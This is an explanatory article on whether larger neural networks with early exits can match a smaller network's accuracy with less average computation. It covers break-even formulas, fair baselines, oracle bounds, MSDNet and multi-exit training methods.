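# Larger Neural Networks with Early Exit: Can They Reach a Given Accuracy with Less Average Computation?

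## What early exit is and what is claimed for larger networks

Early exit lets a neural network stop computing part-way through on easy inputs, so that only hard inputs go through the whole network. Ordinarily a network does the same amount of computation for every input, so an image classifier passes a photograph of a plain blue sky through as many layers as a photograph of a crowded street. With early exit the amount varies from input to input, and the average matters for a power bill or a phone battery. Engineers have mostly used the technique to reduce the computation of a network they already have, usually with some loss of accuracy. A more ambitious idea is to use a larger network and let easy inputs exit early, aiming for higher accuracy than a smaller network with the same average computation.

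### Layers, FLOPs and exit heads

A typical neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues (2020), in *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?*, write this as hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁), where fᵢ is the operation of layer i and hᵢ is its output. The last layer's output is the network's answer. In an image classifier, the answer is a score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so they can be read as probabilities. According to Laskaridis, Kouris and Lane (2021), in *Adaptive Inference through Early-Exit Networks*, shallow layers typically extract low-level features such as edges, and deeper layers build on these to extract features closer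 to the meaning of the picture. A network runs to completion when every input passes through every layer.

The usual measure of computation is FLOPs, the number of floating-point operations (in practice, additions and multiplications) needed to process one input. A layer that connects 1,000 incoming numbers to 500 outgoing ones has 500,000 weights, each used in one multiplication and one addition, so the layer takes about a million FLOPs whatever the input. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) counts a multiply-add pair as two operations, while many computer-vision papers count it as one, so a comparison that mixes the two conventions is off by a factor of two. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, the speed of a chip.) FLOPs are also only a proxy for efficiency. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) lists them beside latency, throughput,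 memory access and parameter count, which each give a different view of efficiency.

An exit head is a small classifier attached to an intermediate layer. It computes a complete prediction yᵢ = cᵢ(hᵢ), where cᵢ typically has only one or two layers. An exit rule then decides whether to accept the prediction, most commonly by comparing its confidence, the largest softmax probability, with a threshold. If the confidence clears the threshold, the network returns the prediction and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it continues from hᵢ, and only the head's computation is wasted. A cascade of separate models, run from small to large, wastes more computation on hard inputs. *Dynamic Neural Networks* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points out that each model in a cascade reuses none of the features the previous one computed.

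### An easy image and a hard one

*Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with two photographs of horses, one in a standard pose and one from a rare viewpoint. As an example with invented numbers, suppose both go through a network that takes 200 million FLOPs to run in full, with one exit head a quarter of the way up and a threshold of 0.9. The first quarter takes 50 million FLOPs and the head another 2 million. For the horse in the standard pose, the head gives "horse" a probability of 0.96, which is above the threshold, so the computation stops at 52 million FLOPs. For the horse from the rare viewpoint, the head gives "horse" 0.41 and "dog" 0.35, so the other three quarters of the network run as well. The last layer classifies it correctly after a total of 202 million FLOPs, 2 million more than the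 same network would have used without an exit head.

Let Cₖ be the FLOPs needed to reach exit k, including those used by every head on the way, and let qₖ be the share of inputs that stop there. The average FLOPs per input is the sum of qₖ × Cₖ over all exits, with the last layer counted as the final exit. If 700 images in 1,000 behave like the easy horse and 300 like the hard one, the average is 0.7 × 52 + 0.3 × 202, or about 97 million FLOPs, less than half that of the full network. The shares depend on the threshold and the mix of images as much as on the network, so early exit would save nothing if every image were like the hard horse.

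Real networks sort images roughly in this way. Huang and colleagues show test images from two classes, "red wine" and "volcano". The images classified correctly at the first exit look typical of their class, and the ones that needed the last layer look unusual. The display is more an illustration than a measurement, because it leaves out images that exited early with a wrong label, which are where early exit loses accuracy.

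### From a cheaper network to a larger one

Early exit is ordinarily used to make a given network faster. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, added two exits to ResNet-110, a 110-layer image classifier, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At the thresholds they selected, 41.5% of the images left at the first exit, 13.8% at the second and 44.7% at the end. Time per image on a CPU fell from 137.2 to 73.5 milliseconds, and accuracy fell from 80.70% to 79.17%. Images ran through 5, 42 or 114 convolutional layers depending on where they stopped, including the layers in the exit heads. The average was 59 layers, or 54% of the original 109. If every layer takes equal work, which is a rough assumption, the time should also fall to about 54% of the original, and it did. Teerapittayanon and colleagues timed images one at a time, because in a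 larger batch the images that exited early would have to wait for the rest.

Early exit usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but not always. Adding exits to AlexNet, an older and shallower classifier, raised its accuracy from 78.38% to 79.19% in the same experiments. Part of the reason may be that the extra exits act as a regulariser during training, discouraging the network from fitting quirks of the training data. Inputs that exit early also avoid what researchers call overthinking, where a prediction that is correct at an intermediate layer becomes wrong at a later one.

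For larger networks, the baseline is instead a smaller network that always runs to completion. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues, 2024) argues that a large network with exits can be more accurate than this smaller network for the same average FLOPs or fewer, and reports gains of roughly 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points on three image data sets. To see how the two uses of early exit relate, suppose that the invented network labels 930 of 1,000 images correctly when it runs to completion, and that a smaller network, which uses 100 million FLOPs, labels 900 correctly. Suppose also that the large network with its exit is right on 97% of the 700 images that leave early and on 78% of the 300 that stay.

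| Network | Average FLOPs per image | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Large, run to completion | 200 million | 930 |
| Large, with early exit | 97 million | 913 |
| Small, run to completion | 100 million | 900 |

Early exit halves the computation of the full large network but classifies 17 fewer images correctly, which is the usual tradeoff. The same large network with early exit uses less computation than the small network and classifies more images correctly.

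Larger networks are claimed to do better because early exit lets them use different amounts of computation on different images. A network that runs to completion uses the same amount on every image, so the small network in the table uses 100 million FLOPs both on images that needed only 52 million and on images for which 100 million is not enough. Huang and colleagues made the same argument about classifying a large batch with a fixed total amount of computation, where using less than the average on easy images leaves more for hard ones. A small network has no deeper layers in which to use that extra computation.

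An early example of the idea is the face detector in Viola and Jones (2001), *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, which applied 38 classifiers in sequence, with over 6,000 features in total. It stopped processing a patch of an image as soon as one classifier rejected it. Since almost no patch contains a face, the detector evaluated an average of only 10 features per patch. In deep networks, engineers first used intermediate classifiers to aid training, then discarded them. Panda, Sengupta and Roy (2015), in *Conditional Deep Learning for Energy-Efficient and Enhanced Pattern Recognition*, kept them so the network could stop early, and cut the average number of operations on handwritten digits by a factor of 1.91. BranchyNet, first presented in 2016, trained the exits jointly with the main network. Networks designed around their exits appeared from 2017, beginning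 with that of Huang and colleagues, which beat a ResNet with the same average FLOPs by about six points on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The two networks had entirely different architectures, however, so the result can't separate the effect of size or early exit from that of a better design. Mofakhami and colleagues compared two sizes of one design, and they describe their work as the first, to their knowledge, to show that "scale can also yield inference efficiency".

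### Why the answer is not obvious

The first quarter of a large network classifies less accurately than a small network that uses the same amount of computation. In a conventional classifier, training shapes the early layers to produce features that the later layers can use, and only the last layer has to produce features from which a classifier can read off the class. The small network has had all its layers trained to classify the input within that amount of computation. Training the large network with exits in place narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and it can harm the later layers.

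Mofakhami and colleagues report the accuracy at each exit on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their small network had four exits and their large one eight, counting the last layer of each, and they trained both with all the exits attached. At the second exit, the large network classified 66.59% of images correctly and the small one 69.02%. The large network did not pass the small network's final accuracy of 71.40% until its fourth exit, where it reached 71.67%. If every image had to stop at the same exit, the large network would be a poor choice when little computation is allowed. The argument for it depends on the exit rule stopping the right images early, which should be the easy ones, because an early exit's accuracy matters only for the images that stop there.

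In the invented example, an easy image takes 48 million fewer FLOPs than it would in the small network, and a hard one takes 102 million more. Offsetting each hard image takes slightly more than two easy ones, so at least 68% of the images must leave at the exit for the large network to break even. If only 60% leave, the average rises to 112 million FLOPs and the small network uses less computation. If the large network is doubled to 400 million FLOPs with the same early exit, the break-even share rises to 86%. A larger network therefore needs both better answers at its final layer and early layers that can classify more of the inputs.

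Lowering the threshold lets more images exit early, but the network will get some of the additional ones wrong. If the large network were right on 94% of the 700 early-exiting images in the table instead of 97%, it would get 892 images right in total, fewer than the small network. A few percentage points of accuracy on the images that exit early can therefore decide the comparison, and the confidence scores used to select those images are often too high.

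In tests on the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Llama 4 families of language models, *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are in most cases better suited to early exit, because they tend to have more redundancy between layers. This supports the claim that a larger network with early exit can reach a given accuracy with less average computation, but does not establish it. A model that needs four times as much computation as a small one still needs twice as much if it skips half of its layers.

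Two other studies compare adaptive models with models built for exactly the same amount of computation, and their results are less favourable. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) examines models that apply the same layers repeatedly. At 140 million parameters, the adaptive model saved no computation over models trained for one fixed number of repetitions. *Does per-frame early exit pay?* (2026) examines software that removes noise from speech and can stop at a different depth for each short slice of sound. Early exit brought little advantage over fixed-depth models with the same training recipe and the same computation, although it had looked attractive here too before this comparison.

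## How to compare the two fairly and estimate the possible saving

As the looped models and the speech software showed, whether an early-exit network appears to save computation depends heavily on what it is compared with. An engineer can choose that comparison before training anything, and can also estimate a rough upper limit on the saving.

### Matching accuracy or matching computation

A fair comparison can find which network needs fewer average FLOPs at equal accuracy, or which is more accurate at equal average FLOPs. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) writes both as optimisation problems for cascades of language models: minimise expected cost while keeping quality above a target, or maximise expected quality while keeping cost within a budget. Solving either problem for every target or budget gives the Pareto frontier, the curve of the best quality available at each cost.

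The whole curve of accuracy against average computation matters because the curves for the two approaches can cross. Varying the exit threshold traces the curve for an early-exit network, and varying the size of a fixed network traces the other. A large network with exits tends to do badly on a small compute budget, because its first exits are inaccurate, and better on a larger one. Someone who reports a single threshold may therefore unintentionally choose one where the large network is ahead.

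The curve for fixed networks should also include mixtures, in which each input is randomly assigned to one of two networks. Suppose one network uses 1 unit of computation per input and classifies 70% of inputs correctly, and another uses 10 units and classifies 80% correctly. Sending a random 40% of inputs to the larger network and the rest to the smaller one uses 4.6 units on average and classifies 74% correctly, without any exit rule. Changing the fraction sent to the larger network gives every point on the straight line between the two, so an early-exit network's exit rule is useful only if the network lies above that line.

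A threshold can do well by luck on the images used to choose it, so the final score should come from different images. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026), a study of image classifiers, picked each exit setting on 5,000 validation images and evaluated it once on 10,000 test images. Even so, in one run the chosen threshold scored 0.56 percentage points below the full network on the test images. Mofakhami and colleagues reported gains of 0.8 to 1.8 points for large networks, so a 0.56-point error could cancel much of the smaller gains.

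Tuning more thresholds increases the risk of overfitting to the tuning data. Bouchard tuned cascades on half of the queries and tested them on the other half, for 500 budgets and 50 random splits. Allowing a third model could not lower accuracy on the tuning half, because the search could still choose a cascade of two. On the test half, it lowered average accuracy in 38 of 45 combinations of data set and confidence score. A network with seven early exits and a separate threshold at each one has the same risk.

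### The four rivals

The obvious baseline for a larger network with early exit is a smaller network run to completion, because that is what the engineer would otherwise deploy. Comparing the two at the same accuracy shows whether the larger network uses less computation on average, but not why, since the networks differ both in size and in whether they have exits.

Giving the small network its own exits removes one of those differences. If the large network still does better, the advantage comes from its size. A small network with exits can be a strong competitor. On CIFAR-100, the small network tested by Mofakhami and colleagues reached 71.81% accuracy with exits, using an average of about 17.8 million FLOPs and roughly half its layers. It was slightly more accurate this way than when it ran all its layers. A small network can also stop early on easy inputs, so a study that gives exits only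 to the large network may attribute to size a benefit that comes from exiting.

A specialist is a model trained for one fixed depth, chosen to match the average depth that the adaptive model uses. Both use the same computation on average, but the specialist uses the same amount on every input, so the comparison isolates the value of giving different inputs different depths. Stopping the large network at the same intermediate layer for every input avoids an extra training run, but it gives too weak a baseline because that layer was also trained to support the layers after it. Even a fixed-depth model trained separately can be too weak if its training rarely covered the relevant depth. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* reports that the adaptive model's lead shrank to about a third of its original size when the fixed-depth baseline was retrained with more practice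 at shallow depths.

The last baseline is a cascade of separate models, which tests whether sharing layers is worthwhile. For the same computation, the small model in a cascade is probably more accurate than an exit inside a large network, but hard inputs have to start again from the beginning in the next model. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) calculates the expected computation by multiplying the probability of stopping at each model by the combined computation of every model up to that point, then adding the results. If two models use 1 and 4 units of computation, a hard input uses 5 units. In an early-exit network that uses 4 units in full, it uses 4, plus the computation for the exit head. Cascades are still a strong baseline. Bouchard's two-model cascades of language models were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate, averaged over budgets, than the best single model available at the same budget.

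### The share of inputs that must stop early

Take a large network with one early exit. Let F₁ be the cost of reaching the exit and making a prediction there, F the cost of running to the last layer, and q the share of inputs that stop at the exit. Every input pays F₁, and the share 1 − q also pays for the remaining layers, so

average cost = F₁ + (1 − q)(F − F₁).

Let S be the cost of the small network. The large network uses less computation on average when this expression is below S, which rearranges to

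q > (F − S) / (F − F₁).

Suppose the exit costs 1 unit, the full network 4 and the small network 2. Then q must exceed (4 − 2) / (4 − 1), so more than two thirds of inputs must stop early. The 68% in the earlier horse example comes from the same formula. Moving the exit or enlarging the network changes the requirement a good deal, as these cases show, all with a small network that costs 2 units:

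| Cost at the exit | Cost of the full network | Share that must stop early |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 57% |
| 1 | 4 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 80% |
| 1 | 8 | 86% |
| 2 | 8 | 100%, with nothing saved |

In the last row, as in the second, the exit is a quarter of the way through the large network. But that quarter already uses as much computation as the whole small network, so no exit rule can save any. As the large network grows, its first useful exit has to move to a proportionally earlier layer, where predictions are worse.

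The total should also include the computation used by the exit heads. Laskaridis and colleagues point out that a head is pure overhead for any input that doesn't stop there, so the overhead depends on how often inputs continue past it. If the head in the main example takes 0.1 units, stopping at the exit takes 1.1 units and the full path takes 4.1, so the break-even share rises from 67% to 70%.

With several exits, fewer inputs need to stop at the first one. The average cost is then F₁ plus the cost of each later stretch of layers multiplied by the share of inputs that reach it. For example, if the 4-unit network has exits at 1 and 2 units, and half the inputs stop at the first exit and another quarter at the second, the average is 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 2 units, the same as the small network.

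Much of the literature uses the large model itself as the baseline, which is easier to beat. In *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference*, Ahuja (2026) derives that a two-model cascade uses less computation than sending every query to the large model only if the share of queries passed on is below one minus the ratio of the small model's computation to the large model's. If the models use 1 and 4 units per query, more than 25% of queries must stop at the small model. To beat a middle-sized model that uses 2 units, more than 75% must stop there. *Conformal Cascade* uses an even weaker criterion, counting a cascade as a saving if it uses less computation than running both models on every query. Any cascade that ever stops at the first model meets this criterion. For example, if the models use 1 and 10 units, a cascade that stops 1% of queries at the first model averages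 10.9 units, which is less than the 11 units for running both but more than the 10 units for the large model alone.

### Accuracy on the inputs that stop and on those that continue

Breaking even on computation is only half of the condition. The accuracy of the early-exit network is

accuracy = q × (accuracy on the inputs that stop) + (1 − q) × (accuracy on the inputs that continue).

Suppose the small network classifies 90% of inputs correctly and exactly two thirds of inputs exit the large network early. If the exit head is right on 97% of those, the last layer must be right on 76% of the rest for the large network to match the small one's accuracy. If the exit head is right on only 94%, the last layer must be right on 82% of the rest, which are the hardest third of the data.

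*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns against using a cheap model's overall accuracy, the figure its description usually gives, in a cascade calculation, because the cascade keeps only the answers that pass a check. If two models are each right half the time, choosing between them at random also gives the right answer half the time. A check that keeps the cheap model's good answers and passes its bad ones to the second model can do better. How much better depends on how often the second model is right where the first one fails.

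Ahuja makes the effect of the check explicit by sorting queries into four groups, according to whether the cheap model is right and whether its answer stands. The same bookkeeping works for an exit head. Take 1,000 inputs and a head that would be right on 750 of them, and suppose the exit rule divides them like this:

| | Stops at the exit | Continues to the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Exit head right | 630 | 120 |
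| Exit head wrong | 50 | 200 |

The head is right on 75% of all inputs but on 93% of the 680 that stop there. The other 320 continue to the last layer, which brings average computation to 1.96 units per input, slightly below the small network's 2. The stopping rule accepted 50 wrong answers from the head, and the remaining errors come from the last layer.

Suppose the last layer would be wrong on 80 inputs if all 1,000 reached it. If those 80 were spread evenly over the data, about 26 would be among the 320 that continue, and the early-exit network would make 76 errors in total, against 100 for the small network. But the exit rule selects the difficult inputs to continue. If 64 of the 80 are among them, the total is 114 errors, more than the small network makes. Ahuja assumes an even spread for simplicity and acknowledges that relaxing this assumption makes the condition harder to meet. It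 is probably the most misleading simplification in such estimates for early exit, because the exit rule is meant to sort inputs by difficulty.

The same calculation can be done for the best possible exit rule, which sends only the exit head's mistakes to the rest of the network. In Ahuja's worked case, the smaller model is right on 60% of queries, the larger one is wrong on 5%, and the operator tolerates 2 points of extra error, so the target is 93%. A perfect rule must still send on about 35% of queries, and a rule that chooses at random must send on 94%. In an early-exit network that uses 1 unit of computation at the exit and 4 in full, those shares give averages of about 2.04 and 3.83 units. A separate small network that reached 93% with 2 units would therefore beat this large network under any exit rule, and the engineer would need an exit head that is more accurate or uses less computation.

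### An upper bound on the saving

Figures that model developers routinely publish are enough for a quick estimate of the possible saving. *Adaptive Inference* (Hor, Qian and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of models, called states, ordered by increasing computation R₁, R₂, … R_N, with accuracies A₁, A₂, … A_N that never fall as computation rises. The paper's oracle is an ideal rule that is told which states would answer each input correctly and picks the one that uses the least computation. If no state is correct, it picks the first state, because using more computation would not help.

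To get a formula, they first assume that whenever a larger state is wrong, all the smaller ones are wrong too. In other words, each state gets everything right that the smaller ones do, and some more. Then a share A₁ of inputs needs only the first state. State i is the first to be right on a share Aᵢ − Aᵢ₋₁, and a share 1 − A_N defeats every state and goes to the cheapest. Adding up the costs gives

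oracle cost = R₁ + sum over i ≥ 2 of (Rᵢ − R₁)(Aᵢ − Aᵢ₋₁),

and the oracle's accuracy is A_N, the same as that of the largest state. Every input pays R₁, and each gain in accuracy costs extra only for the inputs that benefit from it.

The two networks from before use 1 and 10 units of computation and are right on 70% and 80% of inputs. For them, the oracle uses 1 + 9 × 0.10 = 1.9 units, less than a fifth of what the large network uses for the same accuracy. An actual exit rule sends far more inputs to the later layers. If it sends 40%, an early-exit network uses 1 + 9 × 0.40 = 4.6 units on average, and its accuracy may still fall short of 80%. Choosing the 40% at random would give 74%, so any accuracy above that depends on how well the rule chooses.

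Hor and colleagues applied the formula to families of existing models. The image models were tested on ImageNet, and the language models on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending for a short text. Computation is measured in billions of FLOPs per input.

| Model family | Accuracy of the largest | Smallest model's cost | Largest model's cost | Oracle's cost | Saving against the largest |
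|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet (images) | 83.95% | 0.39 | 37.75 | 0.60 | 63 times |
| ViT (images) | 88.60% | 4.41 | 1,016.72 | 23.21 | 44 times |
| Pythia (language) | 67.08% | 78.96 | 2,910 | 304.42 | 9.6 times |
| Llama-2 (language) | 83.79% | 1,670 | 17,570 | 2,423.36 | 7.3 times |

Much of the difference between rows comes from the range of model sizes. The oracle can never use less computation than the smallest model. The smallest Llama-2 already uses about a tenth of the computation of the largest, so the oracle could not have reduced computation by more than 10.5 times. The limit for EfficientNet is 97 times. The lower figures for language models are therefore only partly due to language itself.

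Hor and colleagues call this estimate conservative, and it is conservative compared with other oracles, because smaller models sometimes get right what larger ones get wrong. At the lowest overlap in errors they measured, the oracle for EfficientNet would reach 90.67%, almost 7 points above the largest model, with a 70-fold saving. But the estimate is still very generous compared with what any system an engineer could build would achieve.

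The biggest reason is that the oracle has information about which answers are right. In the two-network example, it passes on only the 10% of inputs that the small network gets wrong and the large network gets right. A rule that detected every mistake of the small network, without predicting the large network's answers, would pass on 30% and use 3.7 units of computation. The ordinary rule uses 4.6 units, which is 2.7 more than the oracle, so detecting every such mistake would close only 0.9 units of that gap.

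Inputs that every network gets wrong account for most of that gap. The oracle sends them to the state that uses the least computation, while a confidence score usually marks them as difficult and sends them all the way through. Bouchard found the same problem in simulations. When scores partly reflected how hard a query was for all models, they passed on many queries that the later models also got wrong, and a third model no longer helped. With ordinary scores, allowing more than two models did not raise average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons. By contrast, the oracle of Hor and colleagues needs less computation with every useful state they add.

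The states are also separate models, each trained for its own size. An exit inside a large network is usually less accurate than a stand-alone network that uses the same amount of computation. If the exit in the example is right on 60% of inputs instead of 70%, the oracle's average computation rises from 1.9 to 2.8 units. A cascade keeps the accuracy of separate models, but it has to run each one it tries, whereas the oracle runs only the one it picks.

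Finally, the table measures savings relative to the largest model, which makes them look larger because the last few points of accuracy require the most computation. If a well-designed fixed network reached 80% with 4 units, the exit rule that uses 4.6 units would be worse than that network, even though it saves more than half of the largest model's computation. A better use of the bound is to plot the oracle's computation and accuracy next to the curve for fixed networks. If the oracle doesn't beat the curve, no exit rule for those states will, and the engineer can stop there. If it does, a practical exit rule might also beat the curve, but this isn't guaranteed.

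*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* proposes a bound on how much an adaptive model can gain over a fixed-depth model that uses the same average compute. The test measures one fixed-depth model at the average depth the adaptive model is likely to use, and another at full depth. If stopping early can't give better predictions than running to full depth, the adaptive model's lead is at most the gap between the two. For a model that averaged three iterations out of eight, the gap was about 0.03 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The researchers' smallest and largest models differed by 0.24, so there was little to gain. The assumption can fail when later layers spoil correct early answers, but the test doesn't require an exit rule or a halting head.

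### Evidence that a model skipped the computation

An average can fall without reducing the work the hardware does. Li, Shang and Luo (2026) demonstrate this in *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* with FeatureGate, a 24-layer language model with a small controller that scales each layer's contribution up or down for each piece of text. The average scaling coefficient is about 0.6, but this does not save 40% of the computation, because the model must compute a layer's output before scaling it. FeatureGate runs all 24 layers for every input, and the controller adds work of its own. A batch takes 25.31 milliseconds, about 31% longer than the 19.36 milliseconds for the same design without the coefficients.

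Li and colleagues ask for separate evidence on whether the coefficients vary, whether the model's predictions depend on each input getting its own coefficients, and whether the model skips any work. To test dependence, they record the coefficients, switch the controller off, and rerun the model with coefficients from other inputs. This raised FeatureGate's prediction loss by only about 0.001. It raised the loss by 1.91 in MUDDPythia, which uses such coefficients to mix the outputs of different layers. MUDDPythia's coefficients clearly matter, but it still runs every layer. Only a count of executed layers or FLOPs, or a measurement of time, can support a claim of saved computation. A 15-layer version of FeatureGate cut the time per batch by 36.7% but lost accuracy.

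The number of layers an early-exit network skips has to be measured by running its actual exit rule. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, the component that decides when to stop predicted an average of fewer than four iterations out of eight, but the usual exit rule ran between 7.6 and 7.9. This is because the rule waited until the accumulated probability of stopping reached 90%, which happens much later than the predicted average.

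The swapping test also applies here. It randomly reassigns the exit depths that the rule chose among the inputs and measures accuracy again. Average FLOPs stay the same, so any drop in accuracy shows how much of the result came from choosing the right inputs for each depth. If accuracy hardly changes, a fixed depth would probably have done as well. If a study also reports the share of inputs stopping at each exit and the FLOPs needed to reach it, including the exit heads, readers can recompute the average and compare it with a different small network. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* cautions that fewer counted FLOPs save time only if inputs leave the batch when they exit.

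## How to build a large network whose early layers can answer

For a large network to match a smaller one's accuracy without using more computation on average, its first exit often has to classify at least two thirds of the inputs and get nearly all of them right. An exit head added to an ordinary image classifier rarely does this. Engineers can redesign the network around its exits, train it differently, or put a separate small model in front of it, though the two models then share no layers.

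### Why ordinary early layers classify badly

Most image classifiers of the 2010s use convolutions, which slide small filters over the picture. Each layer produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers in which each cell describes one patch of the image. The early grids are fine, and each cell depends on only a few pixels. Later layers shrink the grids, by pooling neighbouring cells or moving the filter in larger steps, so each cell covers more of the picture. An exit head needs these coarse grids because a few pixels of a horse's flank could belong to many other brown objects.

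Huang and colleagues attached classifiers at six evenly spaced depths of a ResNet and measured their accuracy on CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose in steps with depth, and the big improvements came right after the pooling layers. The early exits therefore lacked coarse features as well as depth.

The other obstacle is that exit heads can interfere with later layers during training. Each head has its own loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are, and each loss has a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to reduce it. The layers near the input feed every head, so training updates them using the sum of all the heads' gradients. But the features that help the first head answer immediately may not be the ones that later layers need. When Huang and colleagues added a single intermediate head to the ResNet, the accuracy of its last layer fell by up to 7%, with larger drops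 for earlier heads. They suggest that the head causes the layers before it to discard information that only later layers could use.

In 2023, researchers measured the conflict in the smaller, 12-layer version of the language model BERT. They attached heads after layers 1, 4, 6 and 12, trained the model for 400 steps, and compared the gradients of the different heads on the same weights. The gradient from the head nearest those weights was roughly at right angles to the gradients from the later heads, which resembled one another. A step that helped the nearest head therefore did little for the others, though it did not work directly against them.

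### MSDNet

Huang and colleagues designed MSDNet, the multi-scale dense network, to remove both obstacles. It is laid out like a table, with layers as columns and scales as rows, and the finest grids are in the top row. The ImageNet version has four rows, with grids of 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 cells.

The first layer fills the first column by making a fine feature map from the image and shrinking it repeatedly. At each scale, every later layer applies an ordinary convolution to the maps of that scale and a convolution with larger steps to the maps of the next finer scale, and keeps both results side by side. Coarse maps therefore exist from the first layer onwards, and the exit heads use only those.

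Dense connections reduce the interference between heads. Each layer takes in the maps of all earlier layers, not only the latest ones. If one layer discards detail to suit the nearest head, later layers can still get it from an earlier map. Huang and colleagues took these connections from DenseNet, an existing classifier, after finding that an intermediate head lowered its final accuracy much less than the ResNet's.

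Each head has two convolutional layers, a pooling layer and a final linear layer. The ImageNet networks have five heads, counting the last one, spaced evenly along 23, 33 or 38 layers. To reduce computation, the network drops the table's finest rows as it gets deeper. It also postpones any fine map that the next head doesn't need, so it never computes that map for an image that stops early.

In the 2017 tests, Huang and colleagues set the exit thresholds to meet a fixed average budget and compared MSDNet with five ResNets and five DenseNets that ran to completion. At 1.7 billion FLOPs, MSDNet was six points more accurate than a ResNet, and it needed only a third to half as many FLOPs as the DenseNets for the same accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it matched a 110-layer ResNet with a tenth of the computation. It also clearly beat a ResNet and a DenseNet with exits added, so its advantage came partly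 from the rest of its design.

The results don't settle whether a larger adaptive network beats a smaller fixed one, because the fixed networks in the comparison all had different designs from MSDNet. Huang and colleagues also trained three depths of MSDNet for ImageNet, each covering its own range of computational budgets, and reported the best one for each budget. This suggests that the deepest network was not the best choice at every budget. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, they removed the multiple scales, dense connections and intermediate heads, and adjusted the width to keep the full computation near 300 million FLOPs. The resulting plain network was about as accurate as MSDNet at that particular amount of computation. Later work compared MSDNet sizes directly.

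Early-exit networks now have to be compared with more efficient fixed networks than ResNets and DenseNets. MSDNet reached about 75% on ImageNet with an average of 1.7 billion FLOPs. *Tiny Models are the Computational Saver for Large Models* (Wang, Cardiff and colleagues, 2024) reports that MobileNetV3, a small fixed network designed for phones, reaches 75.78% with 0.22 billion. Better designs and training recipes explain most of that difference, and an early-exit network has to use them too to compete.

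### Training all the exits together

Huang and colleagues trained MSDNet on the sum of the losses at its K heads,

total loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_K L_K,

where L_k is the loss at head k and w_k is a weight that the engineer chooses. Setting every weight to 1 worked well for them. *Know What You Don't Know*, a paper from 2025, instead weights each loss by its layer number, so *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) counts an error at layer 12 twelve times as heavily as one at layer 1. Such weights mostly move accuracy from one budget to another. Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, tried weights that increase with depth on a ResNet-50. Accuracy rose by about one point when the network could use its full computation and fell by 1.7 points when it could use only a quarter.

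*Improved Techniques for Training Adaptive Deep Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces Gradient Equilibrium, which corrects the size of the gradients. In a network with three exits, the layers before the first exit receive gradients from all three heads, while the layers after the second exit receive them from only one. These gradients add up, so they are largest and noisiest near the input. Dividing the whole loss by three would make the gradients too small and slow training.

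Gradient Equilibrium rescales the gradients at each branching point instead. In a network with three heads, it multiplies the first head's gradient by 1/3 and the gradient from the deeper layers by 2/3 where the first head branches off. At the second branch, it multiplies both gradients by 1/2. The gradients from the second and third heads therefore reach the first layers multiplied by 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the same factor as the first head's, and every stretch of layers trains on an average instead of a sum. This steadies the training but doesn't change the direction of the combined gradient in each stretch, so the heads' gradients still conflict. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of MSDNet's exits by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

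Li and colleagues also used distillation, training each earlier exit to reproduce the probabilities that the last exit gives to each class. Distillation alone added at most 0.63 percentage points of accuracy at any exit. Combining it with Gradient Equilibrium and a connection that passes each head's prediction to the next raised accuracy at the fourth ImageNet exit from 69.77% to 71.71%. The first exit, where a large network most needs accuracy, improved only from 56.64% to 57.28%.

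Severino de Araujo, Hollard and colleagues (2026) suspect that the last exit is too far ahead of the first to be a good teacher, so in *ADC-RANet* each exit learns from the one directly after it. ADC-RANet extends RANet, a 2020 design that starts with a small version of the image and moves to a larger one only if its prediction is not confident enough. It beat both MSDNet and RANet at comparable computation budgets on ImageNet. The researchers still found conflicting gradients between the low-resolution and high-resolution exits, and they recommend choosing the training strategy by whether early or final accuracy matters more.

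The ordinary sum of losses trains every head on every input, although easy inputs never reach the last head when the network is in use. *Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks* (2025) instead uses easy inputs mainly to train the shallow heads and hard inputs mainly to train the deep ones. This should reduce the conflict between heads, since fewer of them compete over the same example.

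### Reusing the answers of earlier heads

When an input passes three exits without stopping, the network has already made three predictions, and most early-exit networks discard them. Wołczyk, Wójcik and colleagues calculated in *Zero Time Waste* (2021) that using the earlier predictions perfectly would cut the errors of a ResNet-56 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by about 57%. This is an upper bound, because it counts a mistake as avoidable if any earlier head was right, and no real system can always tell which head is right.

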